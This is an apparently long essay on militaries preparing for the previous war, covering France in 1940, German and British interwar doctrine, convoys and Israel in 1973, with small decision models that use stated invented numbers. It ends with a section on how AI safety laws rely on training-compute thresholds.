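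Fortifications of the same kind were harder to bypass in the Alps, where the Italians had no neutral country to go through and few passes through the mountains. Italy declared war on 10 June and attacked in strength about ten days later. On the coast road at Menton, seven men in a casemate held up the Italian advance, and the guns of larger works behind them stopped an assault on the fort at Cap Martin. The Italians gained very little before the armistice.

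The campaign in the Alps is some evidence that the Line worked wherever the enemy had to attack it, but the Italian army was badly prepared, the weather was terrible and the fighting lasted only a few days. A better-equipped attacker with more time might have taken some of the forts.

### The plan for Belgium

The Line covered the right of the French front. On the left, the best mobile divisions were to advance into Belgium as soon as Germany attacked. The army's council had chosen this approach in 1920, nine years before the main building work began. The forts were supposed to free troops for the advance, which would then meet the attack that the forts had diverted.

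France had both practical and diplomatic reasons not to continue the forts to the sea. Near Lille the ground was flat and wet, so engineers would have had to build upwards, and the factories and houses of several large towns stood in the way. The Belgians would also have taken a wall behind their country as a sign that France meant to abandon them. In 1939 General Brousseau, who commanded the Metz sector, told a visiting American officer that a line on Belgium's eastern border required Belgian consent, while one on its western border would leave the country to the Germans. After Belgium ended its military agreement with France and declared itself neutral in 1936, French troops could no longer prepare positions there in advance and had to wait for an invasion before they moved.

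The whole scheme therefore rested on four assumptions:

1. The main German attack would come through central Belgium, where the country was open and the roads led towards Paris.
2. A large army could cross the Ardennes, the wooded hills of southern Belgium and Luxembourg, only slowly. The French expected it to take nine days to reach the Meuse.
3. If the Germans did come that way, French reserves would get to the river before they could cross it in strength.
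4. Commanders would have days to see what was happening, decide and prepare a response.

The French had reasons for these assumptions. A commission under General Adolphe Guillaumat reported in 1927 that the Ardennes had few roads, all narrow and winding, and that troops could block them with felled trees and mines. The Meuse, behind the forest, was deep and wide. Pétain told senators in 1934 that the sector was not dangerous, but that the army would have to make special arrangements there.

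General Franz Halder, the German chief of staff, made a similar estimate. Early in 1940 he told General Heinz Guderian, whose armoured corps would attack Sedan, that a proper assault across the Meuse could not begin before the ninth or tenth day of the offensive, according to Guderian's memoirs. Guderian thought he could attack by the fifth.

The assumptions were also connected. If the Germans took nine days to reach the river, the reserves could be far away and headquarters could take its time, but if they took only three, those two assumptions would probably fail as well.

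### General Prételat's exercise

In May and June 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat, commander of the French Second Army, which would have to hold the Sedan sector in a war, tested that possibility in a map exercise. In the exercise, as Kiesling describes it, German armour attacked through the Ardennes while German aircraft cut the railways and delayed French reserves and supplies. The exercise included no French aircraft. Prételat's front collapsed, and the Germans crossed the Meuse 60 hours after the start.

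Kiesling puts this only three hours behind Guderian's time in 1940, but the comparison fits his arrival at the Meuse better than his crossing. The invasion began at dawn on 10 May. His leading tanks reached the river on the afternoon of 12 May, about 57 hours later, and his infantry crossed on the afternoon of the 13th, after more than 80 hours. The exercise was therefore almost exactly right about the march and predicted the crossing somewhat too early, though it was still far closer than nine days.

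In his report to Paris, Prételat asked for one more infantry division, artillery ammunition, medical units and a company to deal with gas contamination. He noted the speed of the German advance and the vulnerability of the railways, and warned that French aviation could not seriously hinder German columns. But he did not openly say that the army's strategy for the sector was unsafe. An officer in Paris who read only the list of requests might have thought Prételat had found a shortage of supplies.

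Kiesling attributes Gamelin's inaction, like Joffre's, to a reluctance to think about a problem he could not solve. This explanation is less convincing for Sedan than for 1914, because Gamelin could have kept a strong reserve within reach of the town, and he had one until the spring of 1940. As Kiesling points out, the German army was also not yet ready for such an attack in 1938, so a sensible officer could have filed the report as a warning for later.

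The exercise makes it hard to call Sedan unforeseeable. Two years before the defeat, a French army commander had worked out the route and speed of a German attack and the delay in bringing up French reserves, and had sent the results to Paris. They showed that three of the plan's four assumptions could fail within three days of an attack there, which was reason enough to guard against one, even though the exercise did not show that an attack was likely.

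### Gamelin sends the reserve north

When war came in September 1939, Gamelin first chose a cautious version of the advance, to the river Escaut in western Belgium. Germany had quickly overrun Poland, and he doubted that his troops could get much further before the enemy arrived. In November he instead adopted the Dyle Plan, which would send French and British troops further east, to a line from the Meuse through Namur and the open ground at Gembloux, then along the river Dyle to Antwerp.

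The new line was 70 to 80 kilometres shorter than the alternatives, so it needed fewer divisions. It also protected more of Belgium and made the Belgian army more likely to fight alongside the French. But the Allies risked meeting the Germans while still on the road, without trenches or an artillery plan, and the French were least prepared for this kind of battle.

Gamelin then extended the plan with the Breda variant, which he settled on in March 1940. The Seventh Army would race along the coast into the Netherlands and join the Dutch near Breda. This might bring in about ten more divisions and keep the Germans from taking the mouth of the Scheldt. But the Seventh Army, with seven divisions, was the strongest part of the French reserve, and it had been near Reims, within reach of Sedan.

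In December 1939, General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, warned that a German move into the Netherlands might be a diversion. If the main attack then came in the centre, between the Meuse and the Moselle, France could lack the means to respond to it.

Georges's warning matters more than later criticism because he described the actual danger before he could know the outcome. It also shows that someone in the high command had considered how the Germans might exploit the French plan. Gamelin could have left the Seventh Army where it was, which would have required no new weapons, doctrine or vote in parliament.

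### The Germans change their plan

For several months the first assumption was right. The German plan of October 1939 put the main effort in central Belgium, though its aims were more limited than those of 1914. History Today's *‘The Maginot Line’ by Kevin Passmore review* argues that such an invasion would not have been so immediately disastrous for France. Many German generals disliked the plan because they expected another stalemate.

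On 10 January 1940 a German aircraft carrying part of the plan made a forced landing at Mechelen, in Belgium. The papers confirmed what Gamelin already believed. Because the Germans had to assume that the Allies had read them, they became more willing to consider a different plan. General Erich von Manstein had been urging an attack through the Ardennes, and in February Hitler and the army command adopted a version of his idea.

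Seven of the ten German armoured divisions would now cross the Ardennes and the Meuse and drive to the Channel. A second force would invade the Netherlands and northern Belgium to draw the Allies forward. The further the Allies advanced, the more of their troops would be trapped when the armour reached the Channel behind them. That spring, Gamelin was still sending troops north while the Germans moved armoured divisions south.

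The Line deterred a head-on German attack, as its builders had intended. But the Germans had two ways round it, and the French had concentrated on one. French planners had thought carefully about how the forts would affect a German attack, and much less about how the Germans might respond to the advance into Belgium.

### Three days to the Meuse

When Germany attacked on 10 May, the Allies moved into Belgium as planned. Near Hannut and Gembloux, from 12 to 15 May, French mechanised troops and infantry fought two German armoured divisions and stopped them for a time. Passmore notes that this success made little difference because the main attack had come further south.

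In the Ardennes the main German armoured group had to move some 41,000 vehicles along four routes. The columns jammed for many kilometres and were an excellent target, but the Allies sent few bombers against them. Belgian troops had blocked roads and demolished bridges, and in places small units held up the advance for hours. They then withdrew northwards under their own plan and left many obstacles undefended, so engineers could clear felled trees fairly quickly. The French cavalry that came forward was too weak to hold the armour.

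The Guillaumat commission's estimate that an attacker would need nine days to cross the Ardennes assumed that determined defenders would hold the obstacles. Belgium and France hardly coordinated their plans after 1936, so this assumption no longer held, but the French high command still relied on the forest to slow an attack.

### Sedan

The French 55th Division, which faced Guderian's corps, was made up largely of older reservists and had few regular officers. It had spent much of the winter pouring concrete, which left less time for training, and many of its bunkers were unfinished. The high command had given the quiet sector a weak division so that better ones could go to Belgium.

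French commanders thought the Germans would now stop for several days to bring up heavy guns and shells, as any army would have had to do in 1918. French gunners could see German vehicles across the river, but their commanders rationed ammunition for the long battle they expected. Instead, German aircraft bombed the French positions for most of 13 May. The bombing destroyed few bunkers, but it cut telephone wires, kept gunners away from their guns and frightened men who could not fight back. That afternoon German infantry and engineers crossed in rubber boats. Other German troops crossed the same day at Monthermé and near Dinant, further down the river.

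The attack was most vulnerable that night, when the Germans had infantry on the far bank but no tanks and little artillery there. During the evening some French gunners fled after hearing a false report that German tanks were behind them, and much of the division followed. But the corps commander still had two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks in reserve, and he assigned them to a counter-attack.

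Roads full of fleeing people slowed these units. The divisional commander waited for written orders and tried to arrange a proper line of departure. The French attack began at about half past seven the next morning, roughly twelve hours after the first instructions, with only one regiment and one tank battalion. By then the Germans had a bridge, and their first tanks had reached the high ground shortly before the French did. The Germans destroyed most of the French tanks within a few hours.

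The French had a second chance later on 14 May, when their 3rd Armoured Division arrived south of Sedan with orders to attack, but it needed time to refuel. General Jean Flavigny, who commanded the counter-attack force, then cancelled the operation and scattered the tanks in small groups across a front of about 20 kilometres to block roads and tracks. Guderian had already turned most of his armour west, against the wishes of superiors who wanted him to secure the bridgehead first. Flavigny's deployment would have been sensible against an enemy about to push south.

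His tanks reached the Channel on 20 May and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. Churchill wrote that when he asked in Paris on 16 May where the strategic reserve was, Gamelin answered that there was none. About 338,000 Allied troops escaped from Dunkirk, without most of their equipment.

### Thirty-six divisions against nineteen

One serious criticism of the Line still stands. Forts are supposed to reduce the number of troops needed to hold a front, but in May 1940 France had 36 divisions, about a third of its army, in Alsace and Lorraine, facing only 19 German ones. Marc Romanych and Martin Rupp, who have written a history of the Line, argue that some of these idle divisions might have blunted the German advance from the Ardennes if they had been moved north in time.

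Estimates of how many troops defended the Line depend on who is counted. The Musée du Génie puts the fort crews at about 45,000 men, fewer than three infantry divisions. The other defenders were field troops stationed between or behind the forts. Romanych and Rupp count about 20 per cent of the field divisions as inactive there, while Passmore says that nearly half of France's two million front-line soldiers were serving on the Line at any given time during the war. These last two estimates cover different areas, dates and kinds of troops, but both imply far more men than were needed to work the guns.

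The design required some infantry in the intervals, as the losses of June showed, but not almost twice as many divisions as the enemy had. Matching the German divisions one for one would have left 17 French divisions available for other uses. Gamelin and Georges kept so many in the east partly because German deception and poor intelligence made them fear an attack there or through Switzerland. French commanders could have corrected this mistake without changing the forts.

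Still, the Line probably encouraged the army to keep 36 divisions behind it. The army had spent ten years and more than 5 billion francs on that frontier, and had built its barracks, depots, telephone cables and command posts there. Passmore argues that the advance into Belgium owed much to a rejection of defensiveness, and that the Line's large place in the army's structure hampered the advance. This seems a fair account of the 36 divisions, since the forts needed few men but the organisation around them tended to attract more.

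The surplus divisions would have helped only if they were near Sedan by about 14 May. Most French infantry travelled by rail or on foot, and Prételat's exercise had already shown the damage bombers could do to the railways. The divisions would therefore have had to move before the German attack, so Gamelin's placement of his reserve still mattered.

### Why France fell

The American historian William Keylor considers France's decision to build the Line sensible under the conditions of the time. The French army was about to leave the Rhineland and could not count on American or British troops. His argument is persuasive about 1929, but it cannot excuse how Gamelin used his mobile divisions in 1940.

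The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser argues in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2005) that the Ardennes attack was a gamble rather than a new kind of war that Germany had prepared. Most of the German army moved on foot and used horses. He attributes the attack's success to Allied errors, luck and officers such as Guderian who advanced faster than their superiors wanted. If he is right, the French can hardly be criticised for not copying German doctrine, because Germany had no finished doctrine to copy.

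Ernest May, an American historian, puts more weight on intelligence. In *Strange Victory* (2000) he argues that the Allies had the stronger forces and would very probably not have collapsed if their leaders had taken the Ardennes seriously even as a possibility. German planners had an intelligence officer play the Allied side in their war games, which led them to expect an advance into Belgium. French intelligence collected a good deal of information, but Gamelin's staff made little effort to ask how the Germans would respond to the French plan. Georges's warning supports May's argument, because Georges raised this question and the warning changed nothing.

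Doughty gives doctrine a larger part in the defeat. His study of Sedan, *The Breaking Point* (1990), follows the orders on both sides and finds that the French command was too rigid and slow for a battle that kept changing. He also shows that the Germans crossed the Meuse mainly with infantry and engineers, supported from the air, and not because they had superior tanks.

These accounts disagree less than they seem to, because they explain different stages of the defeat. Keylor explains the forts, May explains the surprise, Doughty explains the failure to recover from it, and Frieser explains how far the Germans could then go. Varley (2025) reports in *The Maginot Line* that Passmore adds quarrels among politicians and soldiers to the causes and rejects the idea of a defeatist national mentality. The disagreement that matters for the proverb about preparing for the previous war is between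 May and Doughty, over whether France lost because its army fought as in 1918 or because one man put the reserve in the wrong place.

Gembloux is the best evidence for the second answer. The French fought German armour there in the same week, with the same doctrine, and held. The comparison is imperfect, since the divisions at Gembloux were much better than the 55th and faced less bombing. But Gembloux shows that the methodical battle could work in 1940 when the attack came where the French expected it and good troops met it.

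The 3rd Armoured Division is the best evidence for the first explanation. It arrived at the right place on the second day, but its commanders failed to use it. If the Seventh Army had still been near Reims, French commanders might have wasted it too. But seven more divisions would have left room for some waste. Even a slow army can close a gap if it has enough troops nearby, as the French did against the German offensives of 1918.

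The deployment seems to have been the main cause of the sudden collapse. If Gamelin had kept the Seventh Army in reserve, France might still have lost ground and perhaps the war, but the Germans would probably not have reached the sea in ten days. The doctrine inherited from 1918 was the next most important cause, because it led the French to expect a pause at the Meuse and to consider a twelve-hour delay acceptable. Building the forts contributed much less.

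Gamelin also deployed his forces to meet a version of the German advance of 1914, and the captured papers encouraged him. He had better reasons than memory, including the terrain and the actual German plan of autumn 1939. His worst mistake was to commit the reserve to a single forecast after one of his generals had warned him what would happen if it was wrong.

In 1914 Joffre had also misjudged the main attack, but he was able to move troops by rail from his right to his left and fight on the Marne. Weygand tried to adapt in early June 1940. His divisions on the Somme and the Aisne held villages and woods in depth, with guns placed to fire directly at tanks, and fought considerably better than the men at Sedan. But the army had already lost its best third, and the Germans broke through within days.

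## When the last war is a good guide

Like the French army, the German army spent years studying the First World War, and probably studied it harder than any other army. It then beat France in 1940, which suggests that studying the last war does not in itself make an army fail in the next.

### Seeckt's fifty-seven committees

In November 1919 Hans von Seeckt took charge of the Truppenamt, the office in which the Germans kept their forbidden general staff alive. On 1 December he ordered officers and specialists to form 57 committees on the army's tactics, regulations, equipment and doctrine. Vianueva (2009), in *Unleashing the Blitzkrieg*, an undergraduate thesis, gives the four questions they had to consider. In short, they were:

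1. What new situations arose in the war that nobody had considered beforehand?
2. How well did the army's pre-war views deal with them?
3. What guidelines had come out of the use of new weapons?
4. Which problems raised by the war still had no solution?

More than 400 officers were working on such studies by the mid-1920s. The second and fourth questions were unusual because they required officers to write down what their own army had got wrong or failed to solve. The French concentrated on a few battles they had won in 1918 and did not set themselves a comparable task.

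According to 1914-1918-online, the German studies favoured attacks that relied on manoeuvre and the initiative of junior leaders. The studies of air power found that an army should win control of the air before beginning other operations, that bombing was fairly inaccurate, and that aircraft had been crucial in supporting the German offensives of 1918.

These conclusions were selective too. The committees drew their tactical lessons largely from German successes, and an army that the Versailles treaty had kept small was bound to like Seeckt's idea that speed could beat numbers. Seeckt also favoured speed because of his own experience. He had served mostly in the east, where he planned the breakthrough at Gorlice in 1915 and took part in the rapid conquest of Serbia. General Walther Reinhardt drew nearly the opposite lesson, that modern firepower had made manoeuvre useless and that Germany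 needed a mass army backed by superior industry. The treaty would have ruled out such an army even if he had won the argument.

So the French and German armies had studied different parts of the same war. The American historian Brian McAllister Linn suggested in an interview with Stars and Stripes that the usual complaint about soldiers refighting the last war leaves out a question: "What version of the last war are they preparing to fight?"

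The German version had a large gap. Seeckt's four questions were all about how to fight, not whether Germany could win a long war against several great powers at once. Megargee (2020), in *Blind Spots in the German Army's Interwar Modernization*, adds that even some of the war's operational lessons "escaped the Germans completely". Germany's spring 1918 offensives broke through, then slowed as the army ran short of supplies and trained men. The German army had the same trouble on a much larger scale when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

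It is also hard to say how much the committees contributed to Germany's victory in 1940. In War Room (2023), the online journal of the US Army War College, Linn and Brian Donlon criticise what they call "future-war-itis", the habit of judging which army learned the right lessons by the result of the next war. If Gamelin had kept the Seventh Army within reach of Sedan and stopped the German armour there, historians might now say that the 57 committees overlooked the failure of the 1918 offensives.

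### The Kirke Committee

In 1932 the chief of the British general staff, George Milne, appointed a committee of generals under Walter Kirke to review the lessons of the First World War. The committee reported in October, almost fourteen years after the armistice. It agreed that an army could regain mobility only if infantry, tanks and artillery worked together to produce superior firepower. It also wanted commanders to act on simple verbal orders that gave their superior's aim and general plan, and to carry on without further instructions until the situation changed. Milne's successor, Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, released only an edited version of the report to the wider army.

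Williamson Murray argues that armies suffer from studying the last war too little, and the late date of this review is one of his main pieces of evidence. In *The Past as Prologue*, Murray and Sinnreich say that the Germans reviewed their tactical failures "with brutal honesty", that the British ignored the lessons until 1932 and then applied them half-heartedly, and that the French deliberately reinterpreted their experience to suit what they already wanted. On this view, whether study helped or harmed an army depended on how honest it was. Murray and Sinnreich concede in a footnote that the Germans missed the strategic lessons. They also complain that some senior German commanders turned to an account of Napoleon's Russian campaign only in December 1941, and that none had the slightest qualm about invading the Soviet Union. The second claim goes slightly too far, since Franz Halder, the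 chief of staff, wrote in his diary in January 1941 that the purpose of the invasion was unclear.

Research has weakened the British part of the comparison. French (2001), in *Doctrine and Organization in the British Army, 1919–1932*, shows that the general staff revised its doctrine continuously through the 1920s and based it on machinery rather than masses of men. But the staff failed to get the whole army to understand the doctrine in the same way. *Interwar*, a chapter on the British and Commonwealth armies, notes that Britain issued four editions of its main field manual between the wars, while France and Germany issued two each.

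British officers had few chances to practise what the manuals taught. The army held only two exercises with whole corps between the wars, whereas the Germans held corps manoeuvres every year from 1926. None of the officers who led Britain's major formations in 1939–40 had commanded one in peacetime manoeuvres. Kirke's simple verbal orders would have needed much practice, because a subordinate given only the general plan has to work out the rest himself.

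The dates also make it harder to blame the delay, since Britain had seven years to act on Kirke's report. Searle argues in *The Great Doctrine Disaster* that British thinking about tanks was coherent and innovative until 1935, when the army suppressed a new tank manual and chose to mechanise the cavalry instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps. If he is right, the worst mistakes came after the review.

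Murray's distinction between honest and selective study still seems useful, although it does not sort the three armies as neatly as he suggests. The Germans were honest about tactics but evasive about strategy, and the British studied reasonably well but trained badly. To call a study honest, a historian also needs evidence other than later victory, such as findings that embarrassed the people who commissioned it. Kirke's report probably contained such findings, since Montgomery-Massingberd thought it needed editing.

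### Convoys in 1939

In April 1917 German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, and British leaders feared their country would starve. The Admiralty had long resisted convoys, in which merchant ships sail together under escort, partly because a convoy looked like a larger target. It began introducing them in May. Submarines sank fewer than one in a hundred of the ships that then crossed the ocean in convoy.

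The main reason is that the ocean is very large, and forty ships close together are not much easier to find than one. Suppose that a ship sailing alone has a 10 per cent chance of meeting a submarine, which sinks it. Forty such ships will lose four on average. Suppose that a convoy of forty has an 11 per cent chance of meeting a submarine, and that the submarine sinks four ships before the escorts drive it off. The average loss is then 0.44 of a ship, about a ninth as many. (The numbers are invented.)

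When war came again in September 1939, the Admiralty started convoys within days. By the end of the year U-boats had sunk more than a hundred ships, but only a handful of those had been among the several thousand ships that sailed in convoy. The comparison is rough, but the US Navy was slow to organise convoys along its own coast in the first half of 1942, and U-boats sank many ships there.

Britain had not learned the lesson completely. According to 1914-1918-online, the navy entered the war with too few escorts, little practice in using aircraft to protect convoys, and a preference for offensive tactics over convoying. It put too much faith in asdic, its device for detecting submerged submarines. In the first weeks it also sent aircraft carriers to hunt U-boats, and on 17 September a U-boat sank the carrier *Courageous*, killing more than 500 men.

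The Germans adapted as well. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, spread them out in lines to find convoys and then had them attack together at night on the surface, where asdic was of little use. In October 1940 one slow convoy lost 20 of its 35 ships in this way. The British had to add radar, more escorts and long-range aircraft, but they kept using convoys because ships sailing alone remained at greater risk. Convoys worked mostly because ships were hard to find in such a large sea, a problem that German tactics could only partly overcome.

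### Israel in 1973

In June 1967 Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground in a few hours, and Israeli tanks then crossed the Sinai desert to the Suez Canal in four days. Many Israeli officers concluded that tanks and aircraft could win a desert war with little help from infantry or artillery, and the army spent its money accordingly over the next six years.

The victory also gave Israel a new front line on the canal. In 1968–69 the army built the Bar-Lev Line there, a high sand rampart with about thirty strongpoints. The army relied on tanks stationed behind the line to stop a crossing, and on the air force to gain time until the reservists arrived. The plan depended on early warning, and the head of military intelligence was confident that he could give 48 hours' warning. His analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that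 could strike Israeli airfields. This was a reasonable inference from 1967, and secret reports suggested that Egypt's leaders had thought the same.

In late 1972, President Anwar Sadat settled for a limited war, in which his army would cross the Suez Canal, advance a few kilometres and stay under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian bank. He therefore no longer needed to destroy the Israeli air force. Egyptian infantry would carry guided anti-tank missiles and rocket launchers to hold off Israeli tanks until Egyptian tanks had crossed. Egyptian engineers used high-pressure water pumps to wash gaps through the sand rampart within hours.

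On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked about ten hours after Israel's leaders received a definite warning. About 450 Israelis held the strongpoints along the Suez Canal. Israeli tanks advanced to help them, mostly without infantry, and by the next morning the division in Sinai had lost well over half of its nearly 300 tanks. A larger counter-attack on 8 October also failed.

This case fits the definition of preparing for the previous war well. Israel's tank tactics assumed that aircraft and armour could panic the enemy, and its warning estimate assumed that the enemy believed it had to win in the air first. Egypt deliberately made both assumptions false. Israel also had newer evidence, since Egyptian missiles had shot down several of its aircraft on the canal front in 1970. Like the armies that had sent observers to Manchuria, it gave that evidence too little weight.

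But the lessons of 1967 still had some value. Once Egyptian tanks advanced beyond their missile cover on 14 October, the fighting looked much more like that of the earlier war. The Israelis destroyed more than 200 of the tanks that day and crossed the canal the following night.

### A choice between two defences

A small model with invented numbers shows why the same habit served Britain well and Israel badly. A country can build a specialised defence, designed for a repeat of the last war, or a flexible one that is less good at any single task. Its losses, in arbitrary units, depend on whether the next war resembles the last:

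| | Next war resembles the last | Next war is different |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised defence | 10 | 100 |
| Flexible defence | 30 | 50 |

Let *p* be the chance that the next war resembles the last. The expected loss is:

- specialised: 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 90*p*
- flexible: 30*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 − 20*p*

The two expected losses are equal when 100 − 90*p* = 50 − 20*p*, which gives *p* = 50/70, or about 71 per cent. Above that, the country should build the specialised defence. If its staff studies the last war and puts the chance of a repeat at 80 per cent, the specialised defence has an expected loss of 28 and the flexible one 34. Preparing for the last war is then the right decision, even though it carries a 20 per cent chance of a loss of 100.

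If an adaptive opponent cuts the chance of a repeat from 80 to 40 per cent, the expected losses become 64 for the specialised defence and 42 for the flexible one, so the flexible defence is now the better choice.

The enemy's incentive to change how he fights depends on which defence the country builds. Fighting differently adds 90 to the country's losses if it has the specialised defence, but only 20 if it has the flexible one. To change, the enemy also has to retrain his troops and buy new weapons. If that burden were equivalent to 40 on the same scale, he would change against the specialised defence but not against the flexible one. The proper comparison might then be 64 for the specialised defence against 34 for the flexible one, since the flexible defence would still face the original 80 per cent.

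The model explains the two cases fairly well. Dönitz had every reason to make the submarine war different from that of 1917, but he could not change the size of the Atlantic, so convoys were still likely to work. Sadat, by contrast, could choose how far to advance and which weapons to rely on. A planner should therefore ask which features of the last war a lesson depends on, and whether the enemy can change them.

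Nobody knows *p* for a real war, and the break-even point depends on the losses in the table, which are also guesses. The model is more useful for showing how a good decision could become a bad one than for making the decision.

### Howard and Finkel on recovery

In "Military Science in an Age of Peace", a lecture given in London on 3 October 1973, Michael Howard explained why he expected armies to get their doctrine wrong. He compared a peacetime planner to a sailor steering through fog by dead reckoning. The last war is the point where the sailor left land, and he estimates his position from there using his speed and course. The longer he sails, the larger his error is likely to be. Small wars elsewhere are like occasional glimpses of the coast, which he may misread.

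Every army is uncertain about the next war, so the advantage goes to the one that corrects itself fastest. Howard argues that military thinkers in peacetime should try to stop doctrine from being too badly wrong and keep officers' minds open enough to change it. Murray similarly says, as quoted in Haelig's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* (2017), that even the best senior leaders form a picture of future war and then meet something substantially different.

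The First World War gives Howard some support. In *Transforming War, 1914–1918*, Philpott and Boff (2019) argue that the French, British and German armies all changed very quickly once the fighting began, and that the French had overtaken the Germans by late 1916. When a method failed, the German general staff often tightened its control and demanded closer obedience to instructions. The Allies could generally respond to German innovations faster than the Germans could respond to theirs, and by the last months of the war Germany was falling far behind. Philpott and Boff also criticise Murray's account of the same years, which they think ignores much recent research.

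This makes Seeckt's reforms look more impressive, because he encouraged habits the army had lacked when it was losing. Vianueva writes that German officers in the 1920s could criticize official doctrine in the army's journals, anonymously if they preferred, a freedom French officers lost in 1935.

Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer, examined how armies recover in *On Flexibility* (2011). He doubts that intelligence or long-range planning can reliably predict a new weapon or doctrine, so he looks at what lets an army cope with a surprise after it has happened. He finds four things that help:

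- a doctrine that leaves room for more than one way of fighting;
- a balanced mix of units and weapons, so that something is available when the favourite weapon fails;
- commanders who are used to thinking for themselves;
- a quick way to collect lessons from the front and pass them on.

One of Finkel's examples is the Israeli recovery in 1973. Within days, tank crews had learned to post lookouts for missile launches, to move as soon as they saw one, and to fire at the operator's position. They passed this on to other units, while commanders brought up infantry and mortars to work with the tanks. The army was short of both because of how it had spent its money since 1967. It therefore had the last two things on Finkel's list but much less of the second. His other examples include the German air defences, which recovered within weeks after British bombers blinded their radar with strips of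 foil in July 1943, and the French army of 1940, which did not recover in time.

Finkel chose his cases knowing how they ended, and an army that recovered will usually look flexible afterwards. Linn and Donlon make the same objection to lessons in general. Finkel's list is still more useful than advice to predict better, because an army can check in peacetime whether it has each item.

### What flexibility costs

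The British army's flexibility about where it could fight made it slower, in one respect, to react once it was fighting. Its divisions had to be able to fight in Europe, the desert, the jungle or on the mountainous frontier of India. According to *Interwar*, the army therefore gave each division only the weapons it would need everywhere, and kept heavy machine guns, tanks and much of the artillery in separate units under higher commanders. A German divisional commander had 138 heavy machine guns of his own, while his British counterpart had none. The British commander could call on more guns in total, but he had to ask for them, and the answer might come late if communications were bad.

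Money also matters, because each extra kind of unit needs equipment and training, which leaves a country with a fixed budget less to spend on everything else. Suppose that spreading money this thinly makes the flexible defence in the model lose 45 rather than 30 in a familiar war. The break-even point then falls from 71 to about 59 per cent, so the specialised defence is the better choice more often.

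A more serious objection is that an army may lose the war before it can correct anything. Howard's argument assumes that the first defeat is survivable. Suppose it usually is not, so the flexible defence has too little time to adapt and loses 90 in an unfamiliar war instead of 50. The break-even chance of a repeat drops to 33 per cent. Even against an adaptive opponent, who leaves only a 40 per cent chance of a repeat, the specialised defence now has slightly lower expected losses than the flexible one, at 64 compared with 66.

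How much time an army gets depends partly on geography. In Sinai the Israelis had some 200 kilometres of desert behind them and could survive a few bad days. On the Golan Heights, where the Syrians attacked, they had only about 20 kilometres before the ground dropped towards Israeli towns. They sent most of their first reserves there and had pushed the Syrians back by 10 October. Even so, about 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war, more than three times as many as in 1967.

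A country without that kind of depth has to gain time with a reserve or fortifications instead. A specialised defence can therefore help a flexible army by holding one part of the front while the rest of the army learns what kind of war it is fighting.

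## What AI safety rules assume about today's language models

Governments and AI companies wrote most of the current AI safety rules between 2023 and 2026 and designed them for language models like OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. The rules depend on at least five features of those models, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on each.

### How developers make, test and release a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Post-training turns this predictor into a useful assistant. The model first imitates example answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts,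 and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Developers measure the arithmetic used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates the total for pre-training by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, or 9 followed by 24 zeros. A compute threshold is a number of operations, set in law, above which a model comes under extra rules.

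The chatbots of 2023 mostly answered immediately. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, first write out intermediate steps, known as the chain of thought. Many models now also work as agents, running code and using other software, sometimes for hours without help.

Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, which test what it can do or tends to do. In some, they ask it about dangerous subjects. In others, they give it a task in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed off from everything else. They then usually offer the model through an app or their own servers. Some developers publish the parameters instead, and after that nobody can recall the model.

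A company safety framework sets out which test results call for which safeguards. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and a company piloted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what these policies usually contain, including conditions for halting development when safeguards are too weak. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release if a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, and during development as well if it reaches "Critical".

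### Training compute as a sign of danger

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the relevant "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10^26 threshold.

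A compute threshold was a sensible choice in 2023. OpenAI had trained each whole-numbered version of GPT with roughly a hundred times more compute than the last, and each was much more capable. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, when there is nothing yet to test. A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms. SB 53 followed a broader bill that the governor had vetoed, and a California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and aimed at developers of the most powerful and expensive models.

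GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely broke the pattern by using less training compute than its predecessor, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It still did better at many useful tasks. Until recently, most developers had used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New reasoning techniques made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance, though Epoch AI calls that figure a rough estimate that varies with the test.

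The effect on a legal threshold can be large. The table applies Epoch AI's ratios to an invented model:

| | Older method | With reasoning techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (FLOP) | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Post-training (FLOP) | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Total (FLOP) | 2.02 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Above the EU line of 10^25? | Yes | Yes |
| Above the California and New York line of 10^26? | Yes | No |

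The two versions perform equally well, but only the more wasteful one counts as a frontier model in California.

Distillation, or training a small model on a large one's output, causes a similar problem. A&O Shearman reports that the original RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The amended definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), mentions only the threshold of 10^26 operations. Yet Epoch AI finds that it usually takes less than a year for frontier abilities to reach open models that run on a personal computer.

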